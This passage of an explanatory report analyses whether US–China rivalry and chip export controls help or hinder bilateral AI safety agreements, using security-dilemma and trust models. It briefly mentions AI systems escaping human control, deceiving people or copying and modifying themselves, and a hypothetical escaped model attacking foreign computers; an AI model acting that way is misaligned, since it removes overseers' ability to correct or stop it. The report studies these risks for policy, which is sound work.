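# Strategic Rivalry, Perceived Containment and Willingness to Make Bilateral AI Safety Agreements

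## What would a US–China AI safety agreement be, and what is meant by containment?

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US and Chinese presidents agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that humans should always take part in military decisions that use artificial intelligence (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). Three days earlier, the US government had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips.

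The United States and China lead the world in AI and compete for first place. Both governments have also said, at various times, that AI could cause harm that crosses borders. An AI safety agreement would be any arrangement by which the two governments try to reduce such a danger together. It need not be a treaty, and nothing they have agreed on AI so far is one. The Trump administration calls artificial intelligence "super intelligence", or SI, in its dealings with China, so a US statement about SI usually refers to AI in general, not to a future system far more intelligent than people.

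### The dangers at issue

Four risks come up again and again as matter for such an agreement: loss of control, AI-enabled cyberattack, biological misuse and accidental military escalation.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop or correct it. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements on this and similar dangers from officials and scientists in both countries. China's standards committee for information security told companies to be cautious with models able to deceive humans, copy themselves or modify themselves. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warned a US Senate committee that loss of control could be a few years away. Wasil and Durgin looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection shows that influential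 people on both sides are worried, but not how many.

In an AI-enabled cyberattack, the attacker uses AI to find weaknesses in computer systems or to write malicious software. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 government and company documents from the two countries, gathered in April 2024, and found concern about such attacks in both countries' documents. The shared interest is awkward because each government also suspects the other of being the attacker. Bessent said in November 2026 that a US lead in AI was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models already being used for cyberattacks.

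Concern about biological misuse, in which someone uses AI to help make or spread a pathogen, is less evenly shared. Siddiqui and colleagues found that US documents mention it frequently and Chinese documents less often. A Chinese safety standard referred to chemical and biological weapons in 2024, but a later draft dropped the reference. President Biden's executive order on AI, the most important US document in their comparison, is no longer in force, so their findings describe the two governments' positions in 2024.

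Accidental military escalation would begin when an AI system makes an error, or someone misreads the system, and commanders act on it before anybody checks. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told the US broadcaster VOA in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's army wants AI in order to decide faster than its adversaries, and that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He added that nobody has yet worked out concrete scenarios in which an AI error starts or widens a war. This is a practical problem for negotiators, who would have to specify which decisions a person must make.

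### From talking to verified limits

The possible agreements differ mainly in how much each side has to give up or reveal.

**Regular dialogue** is the least demanding option, because officials meet at intervals to compare views and neither government has to change what it does. The two countries held AI talks in Geneva in 2024. In September 2026 they held a first AI dialogue within their trade consultations, according to China's Commerce Ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). Whether this dialogue becomes regular depends on the rounds that follow.

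An **incident channel** obliges a government to tell its rival when something has gone wrong. Beijing might warn Washington, for example, that a model had escaped its developer's control and was attacking computers abroad. In September 2026, the two sides agreed to set up such a channel, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

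In a **declared commitment**, a government states what it will or will not do, and the other side has to take its word for it. The clearest example is from November 2024, when Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding covers more military operations but is looser. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech article from Centrum.cz, notes that Washington had not explained what counts as human involvement. It could require a commander to approve a whole operation once or to confirm every strike.

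**Shared testing methods** would give both countries a common way to check, before a model's release, whether it can do dangerous things. This demands more, because a test can reveal what a government fears and perhaps what its own country's models can do. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November 2026 that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for such tests, but no common tests are publicly known to exist.

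Shared tests would take some work. Siddiqui and colleagues found that both countries wanted testing before and after release but often meant different things by it. A Chinese state-linked institute listed hazardous chemicals as forbidden content, in the same category as gambling and pornography. Biden's executive order was concerned with how much a model would add to a person's ability to build a weapon, compared with what the internet already offers. A model could therefore pass the Chinese test by refusing to print certain text and still fail the American one.

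**Verified limits** on development or use demand the most. Each side accepts a ban or ceiling and lets the other check compliance. One example would be a cap on the computing power a developer may use to train one model, with inspectors reading the records of large data centres. The United States and China have no such agreement on AI. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, nine days after the Shenzhen meeting, neither government had said how even the military understanding would work or be monitored.

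A step between testing and limits is to agree on what developers must do before they may release a system. In a 2026 Caixin opinion article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the China–US AI dialogue discuss next?"), Gilad Abiri proposed this as the next subject for the two governments.

The ranking is rough, because a vague declaration can require less of a government than an incident channel that it staffs around the clock and uses honestly.

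### How to recognise willingness

Willingness here means readiness to agree. Nobody can observe it directly, so it has to be judged from what a state says, offers, signs, implements and keeps.

Statements are the easiest evidence of willingness to find, and the weakest. At the end of September 2026, a Chinese spokesperson said that China was willing to maintain exchanges with Washington, according to the headline of Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), without committing Beijing to anything. An offer is stronger evidence because it names something the other side could accept, although a government can make an offer that it expects its rival to refuse. Bessent's remark about exchanging testing practices comes close to an offer.

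When a state signs a text, others can hold it to the wording. Both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which they, 26 other states and the European Union acknowledged risks from the most advanced AI. The Shenzhen understanding falls short of this, since VOA found no mention of it in any written statement from the talks. The two governments also described it differently. Bessent spoke of major military operations, whereas the Chinese account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) has Xi speaking of keeping AI under human control in general.

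Implementing an agreement takes staff, money and usually some disclosure. Keeping it is a stronger test of a state's commitment, but that test comes only when the state would benefit from breaking the agreement. Compliance can also be hard to verify, as with the 2024 commitment on nuclear weapons, where outsiders have no public way to check whether either state has kept it.

These signs can diverge because some demand more of a state than others, they address different audiences, and different people produce them. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, President Trump declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, and his Treasury Secretary announced a shared rule for its military use. Anyone who judged American willingness by one of those statements alone would get it wrong. A government may also talk tough for voters at home while cooperating quietly through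 its officials. Findings such as "China is willing" or "Washington is unwilling" are therefore too coarse to be much use. A more useful finding would specify which sign a state has shown, and for which kind of agreement.

### Rivalry, containment and chip controls

*Strategic rivalry* is lasting competition between two states that each treat the other as a main threat to their security or standing. A rival may simply build up its own strength, as China does when it develops its chip industry. *Containment* is a policy of limiting the other side's growth in power, for example by denying it technology. The term became famous as the name for US policy towards the Soviet Union after the Second World War. *Perceived containment* is a state's belief that a rival's measures aim to hold it down, whatever the rival says their purpose is. This belief can determine how the state behaves even if it is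 mistaken.

*Chip controls* are US export rules that limit China's access to advanced AI chips, including remote access, and to the tools that make them. Developers need large numbers of these chips to train and run the strongest AI models. Washington introduced controls on sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and Chinese companies responded by renting computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that such remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 (cited in Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

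The rule of 16 November 2026 is meant to close that route. A data centre outside the United States will need a US licence if it supplies a large amount of computing power to firms whose headquarters are in China or another restricted country. Centres that already do this have 90 days to get one, as Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* explained. Exporters also need licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with some exemptions.

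*Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department bureau behind the rule describes it as a security precaution to keep companies from getting round existing restrictions on sensitive technology. In National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China’s remote access*, the Republican congressman John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule because it would strengthen national security and help the United States keep its lead in AI. Keeping chips away from an army that might use them against American forces is a precaution in the narrow sense, but preserving a lead in a technology that serves almost every industry is much harder to distinguish from limiting a rival's growth. Bessent's argument that the lead is itself the best defence treats the two aims as one.

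Beijing sees the same controls as restrictions on China. Shortly before a summit due in December 2026, the Chinese Commerce Ministry accused Washington of double standards for criticising Chinese regulations after years of imposing its own export controls and sanctions. It called for an end to "unilateral" restrictive measures, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). The ministry complained of unfair treatment and did not allege containment, though the first complaint could easily lead to the second.

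The text of the November rule contains evidence for both readings. It exempts computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, and covers customers from Russia and Iran as well as China, which suggests a concern with particular dangers. But the licence requirement depends largely on where a customer has its headquarters, so a Chinese company that designs medicines would seem to need the same permission as one that supplies the army. American officials can sincerely cite the exemptions, and Chinese officials the headquarters test. When each country then takes steps for its own safety that make the other feel less safe, the two are in what theorists call a security dilemma.

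### Three claims about containment and agreement

There are three main views of how chip controls bear on China's readiness to agree, and they predict different things.

One hypothesis is that **containment deters agreement**. A state that believes its rival is trying to hold it back has little reason to share information about its AI systems, and it may see any proposed limit as another attempt to keep it behind. If so, cancelled meetings, vaguer language or slower work should follow when Washington tightens the controls. The effect should be strongest for verified limits, because they require a state to let its rival inspect its AI systems.

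The opposite view is that **pressure induces agreement**. Controls harm the country they target, so its government may bargain to have them eased or to avoid worse. If this view is right, China should make better offers after controls are tightened, and its demands should include relief from them. Such a demand would be linkage, which means making cooperation on one issue depend on behaviour on another.

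The remaining view is that the two **are independent**, and that governments cooperate where a danger threatens both, whatever they do to each other elsewhere. Bessent took this position when he said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". Siddiqui and colleagues cite a Cold War precedent in which the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to prevent unintended nuclear detonations. If this view is right, the timing of the controls should be a poor predictor of the talks' progress.

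Bessent is not a neutral source, and the tracks look less separate given who runs them. He leads the American side of the AI dialogue, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, and the dialogue is part of the trade consultations. His department and the National Security Council also directed the drafting of the November chip rule. His department is therefore involved in both policies, which would make it easy to trade one for the other if either government wanted to.

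The events of November 2026 fit all three claims, so they don't settle which is right. The understanding was unwritten and had little content, as one would expect if containment deters agreement. It came three days after new pressure, as one would expect if pressure works. The meeting also went ahead despite that pressure, consistent with the view that the two issues run on separate tracks. Each claim may also be right about a different kind of agreement. Chip controls could leave dialogue unaffected but still prevent an agreement on verified limits.

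## How does fear of a rival's intent affect the choice between restraint and racing?

Chip controls may deter agreement, induce it or make no difference. The effect depends partly on how a government behaves when it would gladly hold back if its rival did, but cannot tell whether the rival would. Political scientists studied this problem long before AI, mostly in relation to navies and nuclear missiles. Much of the later work builds on Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978).

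No higher authority can enforce agreements between states, so two governments can both want restraint and still fail to achieve it, because each would be in trouble if it kept its word and the other did not. The security dilemma makes this worse, because many of the steps a state takes to protect itself also threaten others. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy that strong could also cut off German trade and take German colonies, whatever Britain intended.

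### Two games with different lessons

Jervis used two games to separate cases in which trust can help from those in which it can't. In the stag hunt, which comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau, hunters who work together will catch a stag and eat well, but if one of them leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers stag but may still chase a rabbit for fear that another hunter is about to. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does best by taking advantage of the other's cooperation.

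For AI, restraint would mean accepting some limit on development or use, and racing would mean pushing ahead without one. The two games differ only in how each side ranks its top two outcomes.

| Outcome for one's own side | Symbol | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | R | best | second |
| Own side races, rival restrains | T | second | best |
| Both race | P | third | third |
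| Own side restrains, rival races | S | worst | worst |

In a stag hunt, a government restrains itself if it is confident enough that its rival will too. In a prisoner's dilemma, that confidence doesn't help, because a government that expects restraint has an incentive to exploit it. Repeating the game can make cooperation possible, since a government that cheats now may lose the benefits of cooperation later, but each side has to be able to detect cheating. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) point out in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* that cooperation in the repeated game depends on how precisely each side can observe the other and how much it cares about the future. Verification matters more than good intentions in this game, though it has its own drawbacks.

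Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a government is in a prisoner's dilemma, where it would rather win than accept any agreement, or a stag hunt, where it would prefer joint restraint if it trusted its rival to keep to it. Bessent's claim that an American lead is the best defence sounds like the first, but it would also fit the second if he doubted that China would keep to an agreement.

Jervis thought the harm a state suffers when exploited (S) drove the security dilemma more than any other payoff. A state that can survive being cheated can wait and see. His example was the American argument over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States was far enough ahead to survive a Soviet lead in the hydrogen bomb, while supporters thought that catastrophe would almost certainly follow if the Soviets built it first. Much of today's disagreement about AI has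 the same form. People who think a country could recover from falling a year behind will accept risks that look mad to people who think it could not.

Jervis therefore concluded that a state can sometimes help itself by making its rival less vulnerable. Some American analysts argued around 1960 that both countries would be safer if the Soviet Union protected its missiles against attack, because Moscow would then have less reason to fire early. But a state that makes its rival less vulnerable gives up some of its power to coerce it. Containment preserves that power but leaves the rival more vulnerable, which gives it more reason to act early.

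### When defence looks like attack

According to Jervis, the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack is easier than defence, and on whether a rival can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

If defence is easier than attack, a state can answer a rival's build-up with a smaller one of its own, and the competition tends to settle down. Arms races are likely when attack is easier, because waiting is dangerous. Leaders' beliefs about which is easier can matter more than the truth. By 1914, Bismarck's quick victories had persuaded European governments that attackers would win easily, so they armed heavily and planned to move first. In fact, trenches and machine guns favoured defenders. Jervis argued that if the governments had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches rather than towards enemy territory.

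A state can make itself safe without frightening others if its defensive measures also look defensive. Fortresses can't be used to invade, so a government that relies mostly on them reveals something about its aims, and one that starts buying heavy mobile guns gives its neighbours warning. In Jervis's scheme, the worst case is when attack has the advantage and offensive and defensive weapons look the same, because even a peaceful state must then arm like an aggressor. The best case is when defence has the advantage and the two kinds of weapons are easy to tell apart.

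Few weapons are so clearly offensive or defensive. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman at the disarmament talks between the world wars, joked that the difference depended on which end of the weapon you were looking at. Jervis thought this too pessimistic and offered missile submarines as a counterexample. Their missiles could be used to retaliate against cities but not to hunt enemy submarines, so each superpower could build them without endangering the other's submarines. A state could show good faith by not building anti-submarine forces, but navies also wanted those forces to protect merchant ships.

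It is especially hard to infer a rival's intentions from its AI capabilities. The same data centre can train a model to design medicines or to plan military operations. A model that finds weaknesses in software can help its owner repair them or break in through them, and it is unclear whether attackers or defenders will benefit more. So neither government can learn much about the other's aims by counting chips. The headquarters test in the November 2026 rule can't distinguish peaceful uses from military ones either.

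### Provocation and appeasement

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis used the spiral model and the deterrence model to describe opposite ways a government can misjudge its rival.

In the *spiral model*, a state that only wants safety arms itself, or denies technology to a rival, and assumes the rival can see its peaceful purpose. The rival feels threatened and responds. The first state believes it has given no cause for alarm, so it takes the response as proof of hostility. Jervis's 1978 article quotes an example from the 1949 US Senate hearings on the NATO treaty. Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation claiming to be the treaty's target should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. By that reasoning, Soviet objections would look like a sign of aggression even if they came from fear.

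In the *deterrence model*, the rival wants to expand and sees concessions as weakness to exploit. Britain's policy towards Hitler is the usual example. British leaders had learned from 1914 that fear can cause a war, so they treated an aggressor as an insecure man with limited grievances. Jervis judged that a policy well designed for a peaceful Germany "helped destroy Europe" when Britain applied it to Hitler's Germany.

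A course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare explains that both models describe governments that choose a policy in the false expectation that it will make the other side comply. But the policy that would solve the problem in one model causes it in the other. Threats and concessions may both work, or neither may. The dangerous cases are those in which one works and the other makes things worse.

The theory can't be used to tell which case applies, for a reason Jervis had identified some years earlier. *Hypotheses on Misperception* (Jervis, 1968) argued that the two camps in the Cold War debate disagreed about what the Soviet Union wanted rather than about how international politics works. Those who thought it was afraid recommended reassurance, and those who thought it was expansionist recommended firmness.

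More evidence may not resolve a dispute about a rival's intent. Jervis argued that decision-makers tend to fit new information into what they already believe, especially when the information is ambiguous and they feel sure of their beliefs. He thought this could be sensible. If a state's past conduct gives good grounds for thinking it aggressive, it is reasonable to be suspicious when it turns friendly. Winston Churchill, for example, was right about Hitler without weighing each Nazi action with an open mind.

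Hostility between states does not always come from misunderstanding. *War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988) acknowledges that war can occur even between states that see each other accurately. If Washington does want to hold China down, China's perception of containment is correct, and explaining American motives better would not remove it.

### How much trust is enough?

The political scientist Andrew Kydd expressed these arguments mathematically. He defines trust as a state's estimate of the probability that its rival prefers mutual restraint to taking advantage. The four payoffs in the table above determine how much trust a government needs before restraint makes sense.

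Call that probability *t*, and suppose for the moment that a rival in good faith restrains itself and one in bad faith races. A government that restrains itself can expect *t*R + (1 − *t*)S. A government that races can expect *t*T + (1 − *t*)P. Setting the two equal and solving for *t* gives the trust threshold, the lowest probability of good faith at which restraint is the better choice:

`t* = (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T))`

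P − S is what a government loses by restraining itself when its rival races. R − T is what it gains by matching a rival's restraint instead of exploiting it. The larger P − S is relative to R − T, the more trust the government needs. The formula works when R is greater than T and P is greater than S, as in the stag hunt. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, T is greater than R, so no amount of trust is enough to justify restraint.

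This example uses invented numbers to show how containment might affect a country's choice. The country's payoffs are originally R = 3, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. Its threshold is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5, so it restrains itself if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that its rival is acting in good faith. The rival then cuts off some of its chips. The country now gets less out of racing, so T and P each fall by 0.5, and the threshold drops to 0.5/(0.5 + 1.5), or 0.25. But the chip shortage may also make it harder for the country to recover if it stops and the rival doesn't. If S falls to −1 for that reason, the threshold goes back up to 1.5/(1.5 + 1.5), or 0.5.

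| Situation of the contained country | Threshold | Choice at trust 0.6 | Choice at trust 0.4 | Choice at trust 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pressure | 0.5 | restrain | race | race |
| Racing pays less | 0.25 | restrain | restrain | race |
| Racing pays less, and exploitation hurts more | 0.5 | restrain | race | race |

Pressure changes the decision only for a government with a trust level of 0.4. Without pressure, restraint is worth 1.2 to that government and racing 1.4, so it races. When racing becomes less rewarding, its value falls to 0.9 and the government switches to restraint. In this row of the table, the argument that pressure induces agreement is correct. In the last row, restraint is worth only 0.6, so the government goes back to racing.

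The analysis so far assumes that pressure does not change trust, which is unlikely if the country sees the pressure as containment. If trust falls from 0.4 to 0.2 as the controls tighten, it is still below the lowered threshold of 0.25, so the pressure fails to produce restraint. If trust falls from 0.6 to 0.4 and being exploited also becomes more damaging, a country that would have restrained itself starts to race. Containment could also have this effect without reducing trust. With S at −2, the threshold would be 0.625, so a government with trust of 0.6 would race.

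A promise to ease the pressure in return for restraint changes a different number, R. In the last row, raising R from 3 to 4 would lower the threshold to 0.375, and the government at 0.4 would choose restraint again. The same controls can therefore have different effects depending on whether the country believes that restraint would end them. This fits a warning in Jervis's 1978 article that coercion is likely to fail unless it makes mutual non-cooperation the *worst* outcome for the other side, and that in the long run it may convince that side that it faces an aggressor.

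Nobody has measured these payoffs for China or the United States. The example shows only that containment can raise or lower willingness to make an agreement, and what we would need to know to predict which.

The model also follows only one of the two countries, but the containing side needs a certain level of trust before it chooses restraint too. A longer American lead would reduce the damage if China cheated, which lowers the trust the United States needs, but it may also make winning look more attractive than any agreement, which raises it. A rival acting in good faith might still race because it doesn't trust the other side. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that in their version of the game, if either side's mistrust is high enough, the only stable outcome is that both race, even though both might prefer peace.

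### Proving good faith

If trust is too low, a government can try *reassurance*, which means acting in ways meant to convince a rival that the government does not intend to exploit it. This is difficult because a state with bad intentions also wants to seem harmless. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, looked for *costly signals*, which are actions that a hostile state would not find worth imitating. He found that reassurance can work if trustworthy states will take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones will.

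In Kydd's model two states meet twice, and the stakes of the first meeting can be higher or lower than those of the second. If the first stakes are very low, a hostile state will cooperate in order to cheat later, so its cooperation doesn't show that it is well-meaning. If they are very high, even a well-meaning state won't risk cooperating. At stakes in between, a well-meaning state takes the risk and a hostile one cheats for the immediate gain, so cooperation reveals which kind of state it is. The same reasoning lies behind GRIT, Charles Osgood's strategy of announced, small, one-sided concessions that invite the rival to reciprocate.

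Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set up this game in a laboratory with payoffs in the same proportions as the 3, 2, 1 and 0 used above, but swapped the top two for hostile players. Suppose each player thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other is well-meaning, which is too low for cooperation in a single meeting. Solving the two-round game shows that the signal is credible if the first round is worth at least two-thirds as much as the second, and that a well-meaning player will risk it if the first is worth less than twice as much. At a one-in-ten chance, the range narrows, and the first round must be worth between 20% and 25% of the second. Some range always remains, which is why Kydd could claim that well-meaning states can always find a way to reassure each other, but a government can hardly measure the value of a diplomatic concession that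 precisely.

The experiment's results justify some caution about Kydd's optimism. The 321 participants, nearly all undergraduates, played for small sums of money, and each knew the probability that the other player was well-meaning. The signals worked as Kydd predicted. When the first round was worth a fifth of the second, fewer than 60% of cooperative moves came from well-meaning players, so cooperation was weak evidence of good intent. When the first round was worth twice the second, nearly 85% did. Well-meaning pairs cooperated most often at stakes in between. Yet even at those stakes, they failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time when the probability that the other player was well-meaning was one in three.

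The players were students playing for a dollar, which limits what the result can show about governments. But Yoder and Haynes deliberately chose conditions that favoured cooperation, and the players knew the exact rules and payoffs. Officials have to guess these, so they are unlikely to do better. The result gives some support to *offensive realists*, who hold that states can never be sure of each other's intentions and so have to assume the worst. It doesn't support the strong version of that view, since the players did learn from costly signals.

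By this standard, a spoken understanding that humans should take part in military decisions is weak reassurance, because a government could agree to it while intending to ignore it. Letting the other side watch a developer pause a valuable training run would be much stronger reassurance. Washington could send a costly signal by easing chip controls, since a United States intent on holding China down would lose by doing so. But easing them would be a gamble if China's aims were hostile, which is the danger described in the deterrence model.

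### When an accident would harm both countries

In the games so far, the danger comes from the rival. But losing control of an AI system could hurt the country that built it as well as its rival, and several researchers have modelled races in which that can happen.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) assumes that several teams compete to build the first AI, that this AI will be extremely powerful, and that a team can go faster by skimping on safety. In this model, more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger of disaster, especially if winning depends more on taking risks than on skill.

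A simplified two-team case, again with invented numbers, shows how enmity can lead to racing. The leading team takes enough care to have an 80% chance of avoiding disaster. The runner-up can overtake it only by cutting corners, which would lower the runner-up's own chance to 60%. The runner-up values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. If it doesn't much mind the leader winning safely, and values that at 0.9, waiting is worth 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. Overtaking is worth 0.6, so it waits. If it hates the leader enough to value the leader's safe victory at only 0.5, waiting is worth 0.4, so it overtakes, and the chance of disaster doubles from 20% to 40%. If it were so far behind that overtaking meant cutting its chance of avoiding disaster to 30%, it would wait despite the hatred.

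Containment could affect both factors. Chip controls may widen the gap by slowing China down, making a desperate rush less attractive, but they may also increase enmity by convincing China that the United States is out to hold it back. The model doesn't determine which effect is larger.

*Racing to the precipice* also finds, surprisingly, that teams face more danger when they know more about each other. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) has more mixed results. It models states that trade safety against performance in a race for a dangerous military technology, where a disaster would affect every state. States that learn how capable their rivals are may compete less if they discover they are far apart, or compete harder at the expense of safety if they discover they are close. Races are usually more dangerous when a small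 lead greatly increases the chance of victory. If this is right, openness about AI capabilities does not always reduce competition, and an agreement to share test results might need to withhold some of them.

The size of the gap matters in other models too, though not always in the same direction. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a moderately hostile state that is behind does not use a risky technology until it has caught up. A very hostile state that is close behind may use the technology before anybody knows how to make it safe, and in some conditions letting that state catch up reduces the shared risk. *The IAEA Solution* models a bargain in which the lagging state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a deal can be self-enforcing, but when the rewards for being first are high, it works only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. These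 are theoretical results about simplified states, but they suggest that staying as far ahead as possible is not a safe general rule.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that two assumptions that might persuade the United States to race also make a race extremely dangerous. The first is that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would give its owner a decisive military advantage. The second is that states act rationally and put survival first. They argue that a race would raise the risks of war between great powers, of losing control of the technology and of undermining liberal democracy. War becomes more likely because a rival facing a decisive defeat has a reason to act before it happens. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to escalate into war.

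Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a "trust dilemma" (another name for the stag hunt) and that cooperation is preferable and achievable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) similarly argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

The threshold formula shows how the risk of a shared accident can change the game. In a prisoner's dilemma with R = 3, T = 3.5, P = 1 and S = 0, no amount of trust produces restraint. Suppose racing could also cause an accident that hurts both countries, with expected damage to each of 1 if one races and 1.5 if both do. T then falls to 2.5, P to −0.5 and S to −1. Joint restraint is now the best outcome, and the threshold is 0.5. If the damage were twice as great, the threshold would be zero, and a country would lose nothing by restraining itself whatever its rival did.

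But if one reckless developer is enough to cause the accident and a second adds no further danger, so that the damage is 1 in either case, the threshold is about 0.67. A country gets little safety from its own restraint if its rival is racing, because the rival can bring the disaster on both of them. Shared danger gives governments a reason to agree, but they still need to trust each other, because even in a stag hunt both may end up racing if each expects the other to race.

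The choice between restraint and racing also depends on what leaders believe about the danger. Officials still face the original prisoner's dilemma, however great the real danger, if they think that engineers will solve the safety problem in time or that warnings about loss of control are a rival's trick to slow their country down.

If leaders come to see mutual racing as worse than being left behind but still want to win, they are in a game of Chicken. Each side then tries to convince the other that it will never back down. Jervis pointed out that the prospect of a very damaging conflict can tempt states into such brinkmanship, so fear of an accident could make some governments more reckless in bargaining.

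### States are not single players

All of these models treat a country as one player with one set of preferences. Kydd, in *International Relations Theory*, calls the assumption that states are rational "clearly false" as a description, though perhaps close enough in some contexts. It may not be close enough for some questions about AI.

Companies build the strongest American models, and they compete with each other as well as with China. The American and Chinese presidents could both prefer restraint while developers in each country kept cutting corners to beat domestic competitors. An agreement between the governments would restrain the race only if each could control its own companies.

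The payoffs also differ within a government. Jervis noted that a military-industrial complex can make weapons attractive for reasons unrelated to safety, which makes cooperation harder even for a state satisfied with the status quo. Leaders also cannot bind their successors, so Beijing might trust one administration's promise to ease chip controls and still expect the next to break it. People inside one government may even disagree about how uncertain the situation is. The newsletter essay *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* observes that military planners, intelligence analysts, laboratory scientists and political leaders work with different ideas of that uncertainty.

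Acemoglu and Wolitzky distinguish *mistrust*, which is uncertainty about what a rival wants or can do, from *misperception*, which is an imperfect view of what it has done. A local commander or an ally may act more aggressively than a state's leaders wish, leading the other side to think the state is hostile. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also describe *misunderstanding*, in which a government does not know how its rival interpreted its actions and may therefore mistake the rival's retaliation for an unprovoked attack.

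Kydd argued that conflict spirals between states that only want security are probably a small share of conflicts, especially as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that this need not hold when states deal with each other repeatedly. If neither state can see what the other believes, a single misread action can start a long conflict, and such conflicts can remain fairly likely even when misreadings become very rare.

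AI creates new ways for rivals to misread each other's intent. If an escaped Chinese model attacked American computers, Washington might see a government operation, and Beijing might not realise that Washington saw it that way. A warning through the incident channel would help only if American officials believed it, which again requires some trust.

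## Is the obstacle mistrust, or what checking compliance reveals?

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states seldom agree to inspections because inspectors learn where a state is weak as well as whether it is keeping its word. They find the rarity of such agreements odd because a government that can watch its rival closely enough will see any cheating in time to respond, so it should not need to trust the rival's intentions.

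Coe and Vaynman's argument competes with the view that hostile intent blocks agreement. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American think tank, still defends that view and mocks the idea that "opponents with hostile designs" would limit the capabilities they most need. If NIPP is right, better inspection won't help much, whereas Coe and Vaynman's argument implies that rivals who still dislike each other could reach agreements once there is a safer way to check compliance.

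### How much inspection a deal needs, and how much it can bear

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could arm in secret and a second state wants to prevent it. "Arming" can stand for anything an agreement forbids, such as training an AI model above an agreed size. The second state monitors the first, offers concessions in return for restraint, and withdraws them if it catches the first state cheating.

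An agreement needs enough inspection that the risk of being caught makes cheating not worth trying. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement. Their security requirement is that the monitoring state must not learn so much that it would gain more by using the information to attack or race ahead than by keeping the agreement. A deal is possible only if some amount of inspection meets both requirements.

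Leaving out a small discount for delay, the floor comes from this condition:

`[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k`

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. S is what the two states jointly gain from the deal, all of which can go towards rewarding compliance. G is what a cheating state gains by succeeding instead of getting caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward the cheating state can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

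In an invented example, S = 10, G = 40 and k = 1. If a secret effort has a 10% chance of success in each period, the monitoring state must be able to detect at least 22% of unfinished efforts. If the chance is 20%, it must detect about 63%. In this example, any inspection able to detect more than half would also show the monitoring state how to cripple the other's programme. A deal is therefore possible when the chance of success is 10%, with detection between 22% and 50%, but not when it is 20%, even though both states would gain from one.

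Without the ceiling, Coe and Vaynman find that a deal is always possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. If monitoring were perfect, the monitoring state would see a breach at once and could respond as it would have without an agreement. Signing would leave it no worse off, and both sides would save the cost of competing. In an online appendix, they show that their main results hold when both states can arm.

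So hostile aims cannot block agreement on their own in this model, but that result depends on strong assumptions. One is that the monitoring state punishes the violations it detects. NIPP complains that Washington usually doesn't, because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and that it keeps complying with agreements long after its opponents have stopped. Another is that the rivals can divide whatever they are competing for. That may not hold if leaders believe that the first country to build superintelligence will take everything.

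### What earlier inspectors might have seen

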